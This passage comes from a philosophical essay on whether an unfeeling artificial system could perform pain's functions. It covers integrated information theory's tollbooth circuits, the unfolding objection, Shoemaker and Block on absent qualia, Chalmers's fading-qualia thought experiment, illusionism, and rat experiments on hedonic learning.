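| Goes through a cycle of eight states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a single whole, according to IIT | Yes | Yes | No |
| φₛ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Φ | 21.01 | 3.64 | Low, in two separate parts |

In circuit 3, unit A switches on or off with every coin. It affects units B and C, but they have no connections back to it. A cut in that direction would change nothing, so φₛ is zero and the circuit counts as two small things instead of one. Circuits 1 and 2 have equal φₛ, but the parts of circuit 1 constrain one another in many more ways, so it would have a richer experience.

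The circuits could count touches on a hot plate and pull a robot arm away at the eighth. They would have the same protective function, but IIT would still imply that their experiences differ. They also share a machine table, since each has eight states and responds to each input in the same way. The example is therefore like Block's, but it rests on a theory instead of an intuition. IIT probably supports his view of the China case too. Under IIT, conscious systems can't overlap, so if the citizens' own brains were more integrated than their radio network, the citizens would be conscious and the population as a whole would not.

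These numbers may not hold under a later version of the theory, which calculates φₛ differently. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that the new value can be zero in a system with no randomness, even where cutting connections does make a difference. The three tollbooth circuits have no randomness, so someone would have to redo the calculation, perhaps with slightly unreliable units, to find out whether the contrast between them remains.

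The theory's defenders draw the same conclusion about computers. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a very simple stored-program computer that simulated another small system, matching its function completely. According to IIT, the two had different experiences, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues think a computer might even simulate the neurons in someone's brain without having that person's experience. *Consciousness* (2014), an earlier account of the theory, compares this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer running it.

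IIT doesn't make feeling depend on living tissue, however. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious in the same sense as people are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that many causal structures can carry out the same algorithm, and IIT ties consciousness to the causal structure. According to IIT, then, a device could match pain in behaviour, and even in algorithm, without feeling anything, but it would feel pain if it copied the causal organisation of the pain system neuron by neuron, with real connections between its parts.

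Some evidence supports integrated information theory. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) says the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum consists largely of separate modules with few feedback connections. The theory also explains why people lose consciousness in deep sleep, when interactions between cortical neurons break down. But researchers can fully calculate Φ only for very small networks, because the work grows exponentially with the number of units, and nobody has calculated it for a human brain.

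### The unfolding objection

If two systems can behave the same way but differ in consciousness, it is unclear how anyone could test a theory about which one is conscious. Doerig and colleagues used this problem to argue against IIT and every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. In many of these theories, consciousness requires feedback, meaning that a system's later stages affect its earlier ones. A simple light sensor that switches on a lamp has no feedback, because its signal travels only from the sensor to the lamp.

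The unfolding argument relies on the mathematical result that, for any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any degree of accuracy. "Unfolding" means replacing the first network with the second. Scientists who study consciousness depend on outputs such as spoken reports and button presses, so their experiments would give the same results for both networks. Proponents of the argument think measuring what happens inside the networks doesn't help, because researchers are still trying to find out which internal processes go with consciousness.

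Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no feedback but sends out the same signals. The patient would still talk about enjoying the sound of rain. With a similar implant for pain, a patient would presumably still complain that a burn hurt. A defender of integrated information theory (IIT) could say either that the implant doesn't affect the patient's experience, which contradicts the theory, or that it does, which no experiment could confirm. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or unscientific. They also describe a network that, according to IIT, would smell ham while it reported seeing a cat.

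They add that IIT's measure may still be useful in people. Networks with feedback usually need fewer neurons to do the same work, which matters because the skull limits the brain's size. Feedback could therefore occur with consciousness in humans because both occur with efficient processing, and this would explain the evidence from deep sleep as well as IIT does.

Albantakis replies that the objection ignores a source of evidence. Healthy adults know from their own experience that they are conscious, which gives them a reason to trust reports from people like themselves but not from an unfolded copy. Albantakis therefore argues that researchers should test the theory on people, including its predictions about particular experiences such as how space looks, and then apply whichever theory best explains human experience to everything else.

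Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reject this reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if a system with a different experience, or none, could produce the same reports, then IIT implies that experience has no effect on reports and that people can't trust even their own reports. Since IIT starts from what people report about experience, this would undermine its starting point.

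The conclusion about effects doesn't follow. A kettle still heats the water in it, even though a pan could do the same. If a person's pain is a causal structure in her brain, as IIT claims, then the pain can cause her to say that it hurts, even though something else would cause the same words in an unfolded copy. The problem about evidence remains, because we can't tell from the words alone which of the two caused them. Functionalists have that problem too. They say that the unfolded copy feels pain, but its behaviour can't confirm this, because the copy would behave the same way if it felt nothing.

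Some critics question whether unfolded copies have the same function. *When philosophical nuance matters* notes that defenders of the objection seem to describe function coarsely, leaving out much of what happens inside. A talk abstract under World Wide's *Functional Equivalence* suggests that the mathematical result may cover only fixed relations between inputs and outputs. Many of pain's effects occur over time, such as making someone limp for two weeks. To reproduce them, a network that unfolded each moment into a new layer would need an enormous number of layers, and would eventually run out. Other systems avoid this problem. Circuit 3 could count coins forever because its units keep their own states. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes a system without feedback between its parts that has exactly as many states as the conscious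 system it copies, so it needs no extra memory.

### Biological views

Some philosophers and scientists think that feeling needs a living body, or at least the biological processes of a brain. John Searle argued from 1980 onwards that brains cause consciousness as stomachs cause digestion, and that running a program is not enough for a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a view of this kind. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he asks whether artificial systems could be conscious as well as intelligent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. A commentary, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reports that he is open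 to conscious machines if they are in some relevant sense alive. On this view, an ordinary computer would feel nothing, whichever of pain's functions it performed. A replacement grown from living neurons might feel pain, so the choice of material would matter to an engineer who wanted to avoid suffering.

### What the arguments would establish

If the zombie argument works, it would show only that neither logic nor the nature of pain guarantees that a state with pain's functional role is felt. The actual laws of nature might still guarantee it, and Chalmers thinks they do.

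Block says his argument needs only the same kind of possibility as the zombie argument, though he also thinks it isn't obvious that the laws of nature rule out the China system. If those laws allow the system and it would feel nothing, then an equivalent without feeling is possible under the actual laws, at the level of detail that a machine table describes. But Block's only support for the claim that the system would feel nothing is a doubt that it would feel anything.

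IIT and the biological view concern what is possible under the actual laws of nature, and neither requires zombies to be possible. If either view is correct, people can already build systems that perform some of pain's functions without feeling pain, and systems that performed more of them would not have to feel it either. However, both are theories about which physical systems feel, and both could be wrong. They also disagree about whether a silicon copy of the pain system with all the right connections would feel pain. IIT implies that it would and the biological view implies that it would not, though the copy would complain of pain in either case.

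## Why think whatever fills the role must feel?

Someone with toothache holds her jaw, rings the dentist and complains. She also believes that her tooth hurts. A state that did everything pain does without being felt would cause this belief too, and someone in that state would be as sure of being in pain as she is. Some philosophers think this makes such a state impossible.

### What an unfeeling equivalent would make its owner believe

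Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, replied to Block and Fodor by looking at what pain does to people's beliefs. A toothache usually makes people believe that something is wrong with the tooth. It also makes them believe that they feel a certain way, which they dislike. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of pain's role is to cause the belief that one feels pain.
2. A state that filled the whole role without any feeling would therefore cause the same belief.
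3. So if such a state were possible, the feeling of pain would make no difference to what people believe about it, or to anything else.
4. Nobody can know about something that makes no difference to anything.
5. So if such a state were possible, people could not know that their own pains feel like anything.
6. But they do know this.
7. So such a state is impossible.

Shoemaker argues that a brain scan would not help settle whether someone feels pain. Suppose a scan shows that a man who complains of toothache lacks a brain state that everybody else has when they complain of pain. This would be evidence that he feels nothing only if the others knew that their own brain state came with a feeling. Their evidence for that is their behavior and introspection, and the man has the same evidence about himself.

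Shoemaker assumes that when people say a tooth hurts, they are talking about something they can know about. He denies relying on the view, which some philosophers have argued for, that a claim nobody could check is meaningless. He adds that if the feeling had no effects, a causal theory of how words get their meaning would imply that people couldn't even refer to it.

He thinks an unfeeling equivalent isn't even logically possible. He allows that people who use colour words in the same way might see colours differently, but he finds this kind of difference more problematic for pain.

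### Genuine pain and ersatz pain

In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) rejected step 3. He called a state "ersatz pain" if it plays pain's role but feels like nothing. He argued that genuine pain might have its effects because of how it feels, even if ersatz pain could produce the same effects in another way.

His example is a body whose head contains a little man instead of a brain. Lights show the man what the senses are detecting, and he presses buttons to move the body. Like the population of China, he is carrying out one person's machine table, so when that person has a headache and calls for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too. The man pressing the buttons may feel fine. (Block doesn't offer this as proof that ersatz pain is possible, and says that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.)

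Even if the body has only ersatz pain, we can't infer from that why the person calls for aspirin. Block compares the person to a hydraulic computer, which works by the flow of a fluid. An electrical computer could do the same calculations, but that doesn't mean the fluid makes no difference to the hydraulic one. He thinks Shoemaker pictures feelings as more like the colour of the wires in a sealed computer. The colour makes no difference to what the computer does, and nobody outside could find out what it is.

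The phrase "makes no difference" could mean two things. The first is that a pain could lose its feeling and still have all its effects, as a wire could lose its colour and still carry current. Block accepts that nobody could know about a feature like that, but the possibility of ersatz pain doesn't show that feeling is such a feature. The second is only that some other state, without feeling, could have the same effects. This does follow if ersatz pain is possible, but step 4 would then mean that nobody can know about a feature of one state if a different state could do the same job without it. Block thinks that reading of step 4 assumes what Shoemaker set out to prove.

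Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, and said that accepting absent qualia means holding that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind. His earlier remarks about the brain scan suggest how the argument might survive the example of the fluid. Suppose the way a toothache feels causes the belief that it hurts. An ersatz toothache would cause the same belief by another route, so a person could not tell from her belief which kind of toothache she had. Macpherson (2010) describes the worry similarly in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*. However convinced someone is that she has a pain as well as a belief about it, her unfeeling counterpart is just as convinced.

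A person in pain may not need to be able to tell herself apart from an unfeeling counterpart to know that she is in pain. People can know that there is a cup on the table by looking at it, although a hallucination could have caused the same belief. Some philosophers explain this by saying that beliefs from a reliable source, such as sight, can be knowledge even if the believer can't check the source. Macpherson finds this unsatisfying for feelings, because people know that they have them whether or not they know how reliable introspection is. She proposes that introspecting a real pain and merely seeming to introspect one are different kinds of state. Both the person and her counterpart believe they are in pain, but only the person has the pain itself as evidence.

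If either account is right, people can know that they feel pain even though ersatz pain is possible, and Shoemaker's argument fails. Block's position is therefore stronger, unless knowledge of one's own pain has to meet a higher standard than knowledge of a cup.

But this doesn't show that ersatz pain is possible. *Function and Phenomenology* quotes the philosopher David Cole's complaint that a critic who simply supposes a functional duplicate without experience has already assumed that functionalism is false. Functionalists can fairly ask for a reason to accept the supposition.

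### Exchanging a pain for its substitute

In 2006 Michael Tye tried to show that an unfeeling functional equivalent is inconceivable. He relied on the principle that two functionally equivalent systems remain equivalent if they exchange corresponding states. Suppose a woman with toothache exchanges her pain for the state that plays the same role in an unfeeling duplicate. If the principle holds, she functions as before and still believes that her tooth hurts, although she has just lost an agonising pain. Anyone who thinks she would have to notice the loss has a reason to deny that the duplicate was possible. Tye concluded that feelings can be fully defined in functional terms.

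Robert Van Gulick objected that the principle isn't true in general, because what a state does depends on the system around it. For example, the pain of Lewis's Martian is the inflation of cavities in his feet, which does for him what a pattern of nerve firing does for a human. But if a surgeon stopped the nerve firing and put inflated cavities in the human's feet instead, the human wouldn't act like someone in pain, for instance by reaching for an aspirin.

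Conee (2018), in *Vindicating the Absent Qualia Objection*, argues that this criticism doesn't refute Tye, but that Tye's argument fails anyway. He also thinks the evidence very strongly supports the possibility of absent qualia. A thought experiment from the 1990s avoids Van Gulick's difficulty, because every replacement part comes with adaptors that let it work in its new surroundings.

### Replacing neurons during a toothache

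In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines someone whose neurons are replaced with silicon chips, one at a time. This person is at a basketball game and has many experiences at once, including a throbbing headache. The argument is easier to follow if we consider just a severe toothache instead.

A woman in a dentist's waiting room rates her pain at nine out of ten. A surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. Tiny adaptors convert incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, and convert the chip's output back again. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and removes the adaptors between the two chips, since they can communicate directly. After many more operations, no neurons are left. Because each chip affects the rest of the system as the old neuron did, the woman behaves the same throughout.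 At every stage she holds her jaw, rates her pain at nine out of ten and asks how much longer the dentist will be.

If the final system feels nothing, the toothache must have either vanished suddenly or faded away. If it did neither, the final system still feels it. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that functionalists have to say the toothache stays. Tononi's integrated information theory instead implies that it fades.

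Chalmers thinks the pain is very unlikely to disappear suddenly. If replacing one neuron among a hundred billion could end the toothache, the surgeon could turn it on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Nothing would explain why the change came at that neuron and not an earlier or later one. Chalmers adds that the known laws of nature contain no jumps of this kind. A small change can have a large effect, but there are always intermediate cases, which here would be fainter pains.

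If the pain fades instead, at some stage the woman feels only a twinge. She still rates her pain nine out of ten and, at least if beliefs depend on how her mind functions, she believes it. She isn't lying or distracted. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong about what she feels. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the person's thinking and behaviour change too.

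John Searle suggested that the person might know what was happening but be unable to say so. The woman would feel the pain fading and want to tell the dentist, but would hear her own voice insisting that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers replies that these new thoughts would have nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she thought she was in terrible pain, and Searle would hardly suggest that the chips are having the new thoughts.

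Chalmers concludes that the pain most probably stays the same, so the silicon system at the end has a toothache too. The same reasoning applies if people with radios replace the neurons one by one. Block's population of China differs slightly because its citizens carry out a table for the whole person instead of each standing in for a neuron. But if Chalmers is right, a population that copied the brain's organisation would have a toothache.

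His other argument adds a switch. Suppose that the pain falls from nine to zero as the surgeon replaces the brain with chips, a tenth at a time. At least one step must then lower the pain by 0.9 of a point or more. The drop could easily be larger, since a toothache probably depends on some parts of the brain more than others. Say that the pain falls from six to four when chips replace one circuit. The surgeon keeps both versions of that circuit in the woman's head, with a switch between them. Each flip changes her pain from six to four or back again. Even if she concentrates on her tooth the whole time, she will notice nothing, because the two circuits affect the rest of her brain in exactly the same way.

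Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia". In 1995 he found it even harder to believe in than fading, but he now thinks the fading argument is stronger, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). He also warned that anyone who believes in dancing qualia should worry about their own experience, because the molecules in a brain change constantly while its organisation stays much the same. If feelings depended on the brain's material, they might be changing all the time without anybody noticing.

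Chalmers concludes from both arguments that, under the actual laws of nature, any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a person in pain is also in pain. He doesn't claim that an unfeeling silicon copy is logically impossible. He accepts that fading and dancing qualia may involve no contradiction, and claims only that they are very unlikely to occur. Both arguments also rely on the fact that human brains produce feeling, which isn't a truth of logic. He can still accept that zombies are conceivable, because his conclusion rules them out only under the actual laws.

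### How wrong could she be?

People can be badly mistaken about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, blind people claim they can see, and Macpherson rejects Shoemaker's conclusion for this reason. Chalmers replies that people who deny their blindness have impaired reasoning, while the woman in the waiting room does not.

Mogensen reports an objection from Block (2023). If the woman reports agony when she has only a twinge, her introspection is badly wrong, and it seems natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers says nothing is malfunctioning, because her brain has the same organisation as before. But this assumes that any malfunction must show up in functional organisation, and someone who thinks the material matters to consciousness has no reason to accept that. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis here, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found one.

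People can overlook a dull toothache but hardly an agonising one, largely because agony takes over attention, spoils plans and makes people groan. All of these effects would continue in the woman while her pain faded, so the difficulty of overlooking severe pain helps Chalmers less than it may seem to. In ordinary life a pain and its effects fade together, so we can't tell from ordinary life whether anyone would notice if the pain faded alone.

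The woman's testimony can't settle the matter either. Chalmers says that someone could in principle have the operation and report the result, but that this would be pointless because we already know she would report no change. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticises the argument in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). According to a summary by the blogger Stephen Downes, he objects that the people Chalmers needs to convince doubt that silicon can feel, so they have no reason to believe what a person with silicon in her head says about her feelings.

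*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* describes an awkward case for these doubters, in which the patient himself believes in integrated information theory. After the operation he would still insist that he was conscious. According to his own theory he would be wrong, so he would be under pressure to give up either the claim or his opposition to functionalism. But his insistence isn't evidence that he feels anything, since he would say the same if he didn't.

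### A series with a blurred middle

Perhaps a toothache could disappear gradually, as a heap of sand does when someone removes one grain at a time and no single grain makes the difference. Chalmers answers that his argument differs from the heap puzzle. He allows that consciousness might come in degrees, but rejects the halfway cases because the people in them would be wrong about their feelings.

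Mogensen thinks his opponents can still answer this argument by appealing to vagueness. Suppose that a severe toothache is a certain pattern of brain activity, and that only brain activity can be a toothache, just as only H₂O can be water. During the operations the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether the woman has a severe toothache. She definitely doesn't have a mild one, because a mild toothache would be a different pattern, which never occurs. By the end she definitely feels nothing. So the toothache doesn't vanish at any particular step, and she never mistakes a mild pain for a severe one.

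This reply works only if consciousness has vague boundaries and the brain activity behind an experience forms a whole in the way Mogensen describes. He calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. Vagueness is harder to accept for pain than for brains. It is easy to imagine a mixture of cells and chips that is neither clearly a brain nor clearly something else, but most people would expect a definite answer to whether a woman screaming with toothache feels anything. If there must be one, Mogensen's reply fails. But someone who already thinks that pain is a biological state has less reason to expect a sharp boundary, because many biological categories don't have one.

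### Only close copies

Chalmers's principle applies only to systems that match a brain closely enough to share all its behavioural capacities. He thinks a match at the level of neurons is probably enough, and a coarser one might be. If Cao and Godfrey-Smith are right that a chip can't do everything a neuron does, the surgeon can't replace even one neuron with a chip that does the same job. Chalmers replies that his principle would survive, because it is about what a functional copy of a brain would feel, not whether anyone can make one. But an engineer who works with silicon could then learn very little from it.

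It also has little bearing on coarser substitutes, such as the robot arm that learned to avoid a hot plate. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia* argues that believers in absent qualia have too simple an idea of functional analysis, which can apply at more levels than that of thought. If pain's role includes what happens at finer levels, functionalists can say that the arm feels nothing because it lacks most of that role.

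The argument doesn't cover the smart prosthesis that Pearce hopes for either. Someone wearing one would pull her hand away from the stove and look after the burn, but she would believe that the device had detected damage, not that her hand hurt. That difference also puts the prosthesis outside Shoemaker's argument, which concerns only states that make people believe they feel pain. Pearce can therefore accept both arguments and continue his programme. The arguments count against the view that something unfeeling could have every effect that pain has.

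### If no feeling is left over

Some functionalists think that a full description of pain's role already describes the feeling, and therefore that nothing can fill the role without feeling pain. Illusionists go further and say that the ordinary idea of a feeling is partly mistaken.

In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) distinguishes two senses of "pain". In the functional sense, pain is a very complex reaction to harmful stimuli that affects the body, thought and behaviour. In the phenomenal sense, it is a private awfulness, separate from all these reactions, that the sufferer knows directly. Frankish thinks only pain in the functional sense exists.

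He then has to explain why people are so sure about the awfulness. On the account he prefers, a toothache changes many things in the brain at once, including attention, expectation and motivation. Tracking these changes is useful, so he suspects that brains evolved systems that monitor them and produce a simplified model. The model represents the whole reaction as one quality, the hurt. Daniel Dennett compared this to the graphics on a computer screen, which let people work with complex data easily.

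Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism were true, there would be no suffering, and nobody would ever have caused anyone pain. Frankish replies that he denies only a theory of what suffering is, just as Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Strawson thinks this just gives the word "consciousness" a new meaning. The comparison with epilepsy seems to help Frankish less than he needs. People could see the seizures without any theory about gods, but many would say that the awfulness of a toothache is itself what they observe. Frankish has to say that they are observing their own reactions and misdescribing them.

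If either the functionalists or the illusionists are right, anything that fills pain's whole role has everything that pain has, so it can't be an insentient substitute, and Block's ersatz pain would be pain. A complete substitute would also have to include the monitoring system and the conviction that comes with it, so a being that had it would insist, as people do, that its pain was more than a set of reactions.

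A substitute could still fill part of the role, and we would then have to ask which parts it had and which of them make pain matter. Frankish thinks illusionism promises to make ethical decisions easier, but it may leave no definite answer about partial substitutes. *The Negative Semantic Argument* discusses a theory that explains consciousness by how information is broadcast across the brain. Other systems can resemble the human one more or less closely, and anyone who decides how much resemblance is enough for consciousness is stipulating a boundary rather than discovering one. A robot that guarded its injuries, learned from them and complained, but never monitored its own reactions, would have much of what pain is, and there might be no further fact about whether it hurt.

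## Which abilities are said to need feeling?

An unfeeling substitute for pain might do the job badly. It might pull a hand off a stove but fail at something that needs feeling, such as learning from the burn or weighing it against other goals. This objection could rest on any of three claims, which threaten the idea of a substitute to different degrees.

The weakest claim is that feeling gives people and other animals these abilities. A stronger one is that no creature with our evolutionary history could have acquired them any other way. The strongest is that nothing could have them without feeling. Similarly, the heart pumps blood in people, and perhaps vertebrates could not have evolved another way to move it, but machines pump patients' blood during heart surgery. Only the strongest claim, if true, would make an insentient substitute for feeling impossible. If only the weakest is true,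 an engineer still has to find something to replace feeling.

Even the weakest claim is disputed. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) describe two views that challenge it, epiphenomenalism and conscious inessentialism, which holds that consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviour. An inessentialist can accept that feeling has a useful effect in us, as long as something else could have had the same effect, but an epiphenomenalist can't accept that it has any. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that consciousness has a function because it leads to testable predictions, and they say there is no definitive answer yet.

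### Rats that had to taste it again

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what result the animal expects and how much the animal values that result now. They test this by changing the value. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives the example of people who have eaten their fill of one food. These people no longer rate the food as pleasant, and they won't work for it the next time they have the chance.

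In the 1990s the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often don't adjust until they have tasted the food again. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes one of their experiments. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, and disconnected the lever and the chain so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from using them. Sugar water would have quenched their thirst, but they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they ever saw the lever, pressed it much more than they pulled the chain in the same test.

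The same thing happens when a reward loses value. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) trained very thirsty rats to work for a sweet or starchy drink. When the rats were less thirsty, they worked less for the drink only if they had already tried it in that state. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found a similar result with food in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Making the rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed a lever for pellets, unless they had eaten the pellets before when they weren't hungry.

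Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list further cases, including the rewards of warmth and sex, and foods that rats have learned to associate with illness. A rat that has been ill after drinking sugar water will keep working for the drink until it tastes it again. By contrast, hunger and thirst affect habits and conditioned reflexes directly.

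Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is the hedonic interface theory. Hunger and thirst belong to the systems that regulate the body, while planning depends on a separate store of information about what each action leads to and how good each result is. Thirst changes that store only indirectly, by making a drink more pleasant. When the rat drinks and experiences the pleasure, it stores a higher value for sugar water, which it uses the next time it considers the lever. *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* quotes a 1995 passage in which Dickinson and Balleine describe this as learning about "one's own hedonic or affective reactions to the goal". Presumably pain would work the same way, so someone with a sprained ankle would plan a different route home because of how the first few steps felt.

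This seems inefficient, since a thirsty rat has to discover something that its body could have signalled directly. *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* replies that a loose link has advantages, because hunger and thirst usually lead an animal to what it needs, while its preferences can also draw on what it has learned. A patient can therefore choose chemotherapy, which seems harmful but helps her, and refuse opiates, which seem helpful but may harm her.

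In *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, Campero (2024) quotes the philosopher Patrick Butlin on two conclusions the theory can support. The modest one is that information about many bodily states can influence goal-directed choices only through conscious pleasure and displeasure. The other, very ambitious, is that enabling this influence is the function of consciousness in general, so any creature capable of goal-directed choice is conscious.

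### Does the value have to be felt?

The experiments show that a new value affects the rat's plans through eating or drinking, but not that the rat has to feel anything for this to happen. An unfelt reaction in its brain while it drank could change the stored value just as well.

Tasting isn't always necessary either. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a study by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in which rats learned to avoid a metal stick. Each time the stick came out of the wall, a device sprayed extremely salty water into their mouths. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a strong need for salt, a state they had never been in. Almost at once, the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it, before they had tasted any salt in that state. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla also published evidence that tasting might not be necessary.

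Timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the stick withdrew, but a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the food tray and open a flap. In one of Balleine's early experiments, rats that had been trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they didn't then open the flap. The same essay suggests that older parts of the brain contain inborn rules, such as one that makes salt attractive to an animal that lacks it. Those parts receive signals about food seconds away, but may not receive them about food several steps away. The rat then has to rely on a learned estimate of how good the food is, which it can correct only by trying the food. This explanation appeals to where information is stored and how it travels, and would work equally well if the rat felt nothing.

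In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin lists what a state would need to count as a good or bad experience. It has to pick out something, such as a stimulus or an action. It has to motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, and it probably has to do so by feeding into further thought instead of triggering the response directly. It also has to be conscious. Because consciousness is a separate condition, a state could apparently meet all the others without it. One of Butlin's test cases is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Part of it evaluates possible future positions, which changes how likely the program is to make the moves that lead to those positions. If AlphaGo isn't conscious, its evaluations guide its choices without being felt.

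This is a serious problem for the ambitious conclusion, but a less serious one for the claim about rats. According to Campero, Butlin thinks there is little conclusive evidence for the interface in animals other than rats.

### A planner that nobody needs to feel sorry for

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of a common experiment with rats. The rats learn to get a different food from each of two levers, eat as much as they want of one food, and then choose between the levers. They press more for the food they haven't just eaten. A much simpler program can make the same kind of choice, and can also reproduce the need to taste the food again.

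Suppose a program controls an artificial rat with a lever and a chain. It stores the chance that each action will work and the value of each result. Pressing the lever gives sugar water 80% of the time, and pulling the chain gives a pellet 80% of the time. Either action costs 1 point of effort. While the artificial rat is short of food, a pellet is worth 10 points and sugar water is worth 8. The program multiplies the chance by the value, subtracts the effort and picks the higher total:

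*Chain: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7*

*Lever: 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4*

So the artificial rat pulls the chain. Someone then fills its stomach through a tube. The stored values stay the same, so the program keeps choosing the chain. The rat then eats one pellet from a dish, and a sensor measures how much of the food shortage the pellet relieved. The reading is now 0, so the program moves the pellet's value halfway towards 0, from 10 to 5. The chain's total falls to 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, and the program chooses the lever.

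| Situation | Value of a pellet | Total for the chain | Total for the lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of food | 10 | 7 | 5.4 | Chain |
| Full, but no pellet eaten since | 10 | 7 | 5.4 | Chain |
| Full, after eating one pellet | 5 | 3 | 5.4 | Lever |

The program changes its choice without first having to pull the chain and get a poor result. A program that worked by habit would store only the totals, 7 and 5.4, and would keep pulling the chain until poor results had lowered the 7. The same steps would make a machine change its route after treading on gravel if a gravel path replaced the pellets and a sensor in a cut foot replaced the one in the stomach.

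Anyone can do this arithmetic with a pencil, and no step in it refers to feeling, so something could revise its plans in this way without feeling. Rats may still do it by feeling, and the arithmetic doesn't show that an unfeeling version could have evolved in creatures like us.

A functionalist might say that the drop from 10 to 5 is a very faint displeasure. That would mean the program feels, but it wouldn't show that a program without feeling would do the job badly.

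The hedonic interface theory itself gives feeling a small part in this process. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues write in *The value of consciousness* (2025) that, according to the theory, the value is free of feeling once the animal has stored it, though they aren't sure that this is right. On that view, feeling is needed only at the moment of tasting, and in the program a sensor does that job.

### Learning about combinations

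Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with unlimited associative learning, which is richer than the program's learning. An animal capable of it can learn that a new combination of features is good or bad, even if no single feature is a sign of either. For example, it might learn to avoid insects that are both striped and noisy, while still eating silent striped ones and noisy plain ones. It can learn new combinations of movements in the same way.

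This kind of learning needs several abilities to work together. Moncoucy and colleagues list them as telling complex stimuli apart, combining information that arrives at different times, holding it in memory, evaluating and re-evaluating it, and using it to decide what deserves attention. Jablonka and Ginsburg treat these abilities as markers of the evolutionary change from unconscious to conscious animals, and Moncoucy and colleagues agree that consciousness probably needs all of them.

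Even if unlimited associative learning is a good marker of consciousness among living animals, that doesn't show that the abilities involved need consciousness. Feathers are a good marker of birds among living animals, and birds need them to fly, but things that aren't birds, such as hats, can have feathers too. Computer programs that recognise photographs also learn combinations of features, and few people think that those programs feel anything. Anyone who argues from unlimited associative learning that an unfeeling substitute would fail has to name a step in the learning that it couldn't perform.

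Moncoucy and colleagues think simpler learning needs feeling too. They cite experiments in which people who weren't aware of seeing shapes failed to learn which ones to respond to, and suggest that a reward may have to be felt before it can fully guide behaviour. Even if they are right about people, the result can't extend to everything that learns, because the program learned a new value from one sensor reading.

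### Suffering as a source of drive

The program had its goals from the start because someone chose the numbers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks a creature with a drive of its own needs more than this. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) quotes a 2017 passage in which he writes that "suffering is necessary for autonomous self-motivation" and for truly intelligent behaviour. By suffering he means, roughly, a conscious state that a creature would not be in if it had any choice.

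Agarwal and Edelman say this makes intuitive sense in evolution because all living systems adjust their behaviour by learning from good and bad results, and because an autonomous system has to supply its own drive. An animal that could switch off its bad feelings at will might not learn quickly or well from its mistakes.

They also cite simulations by Gao and Edelman, in which positive states after successes and negative states after failures together motivated agents more effectively than positive states alone. But those agents were presumably computer programs that felt nothing. If so, the simulations show that a learner can benefit from negative signals that don't hurt.

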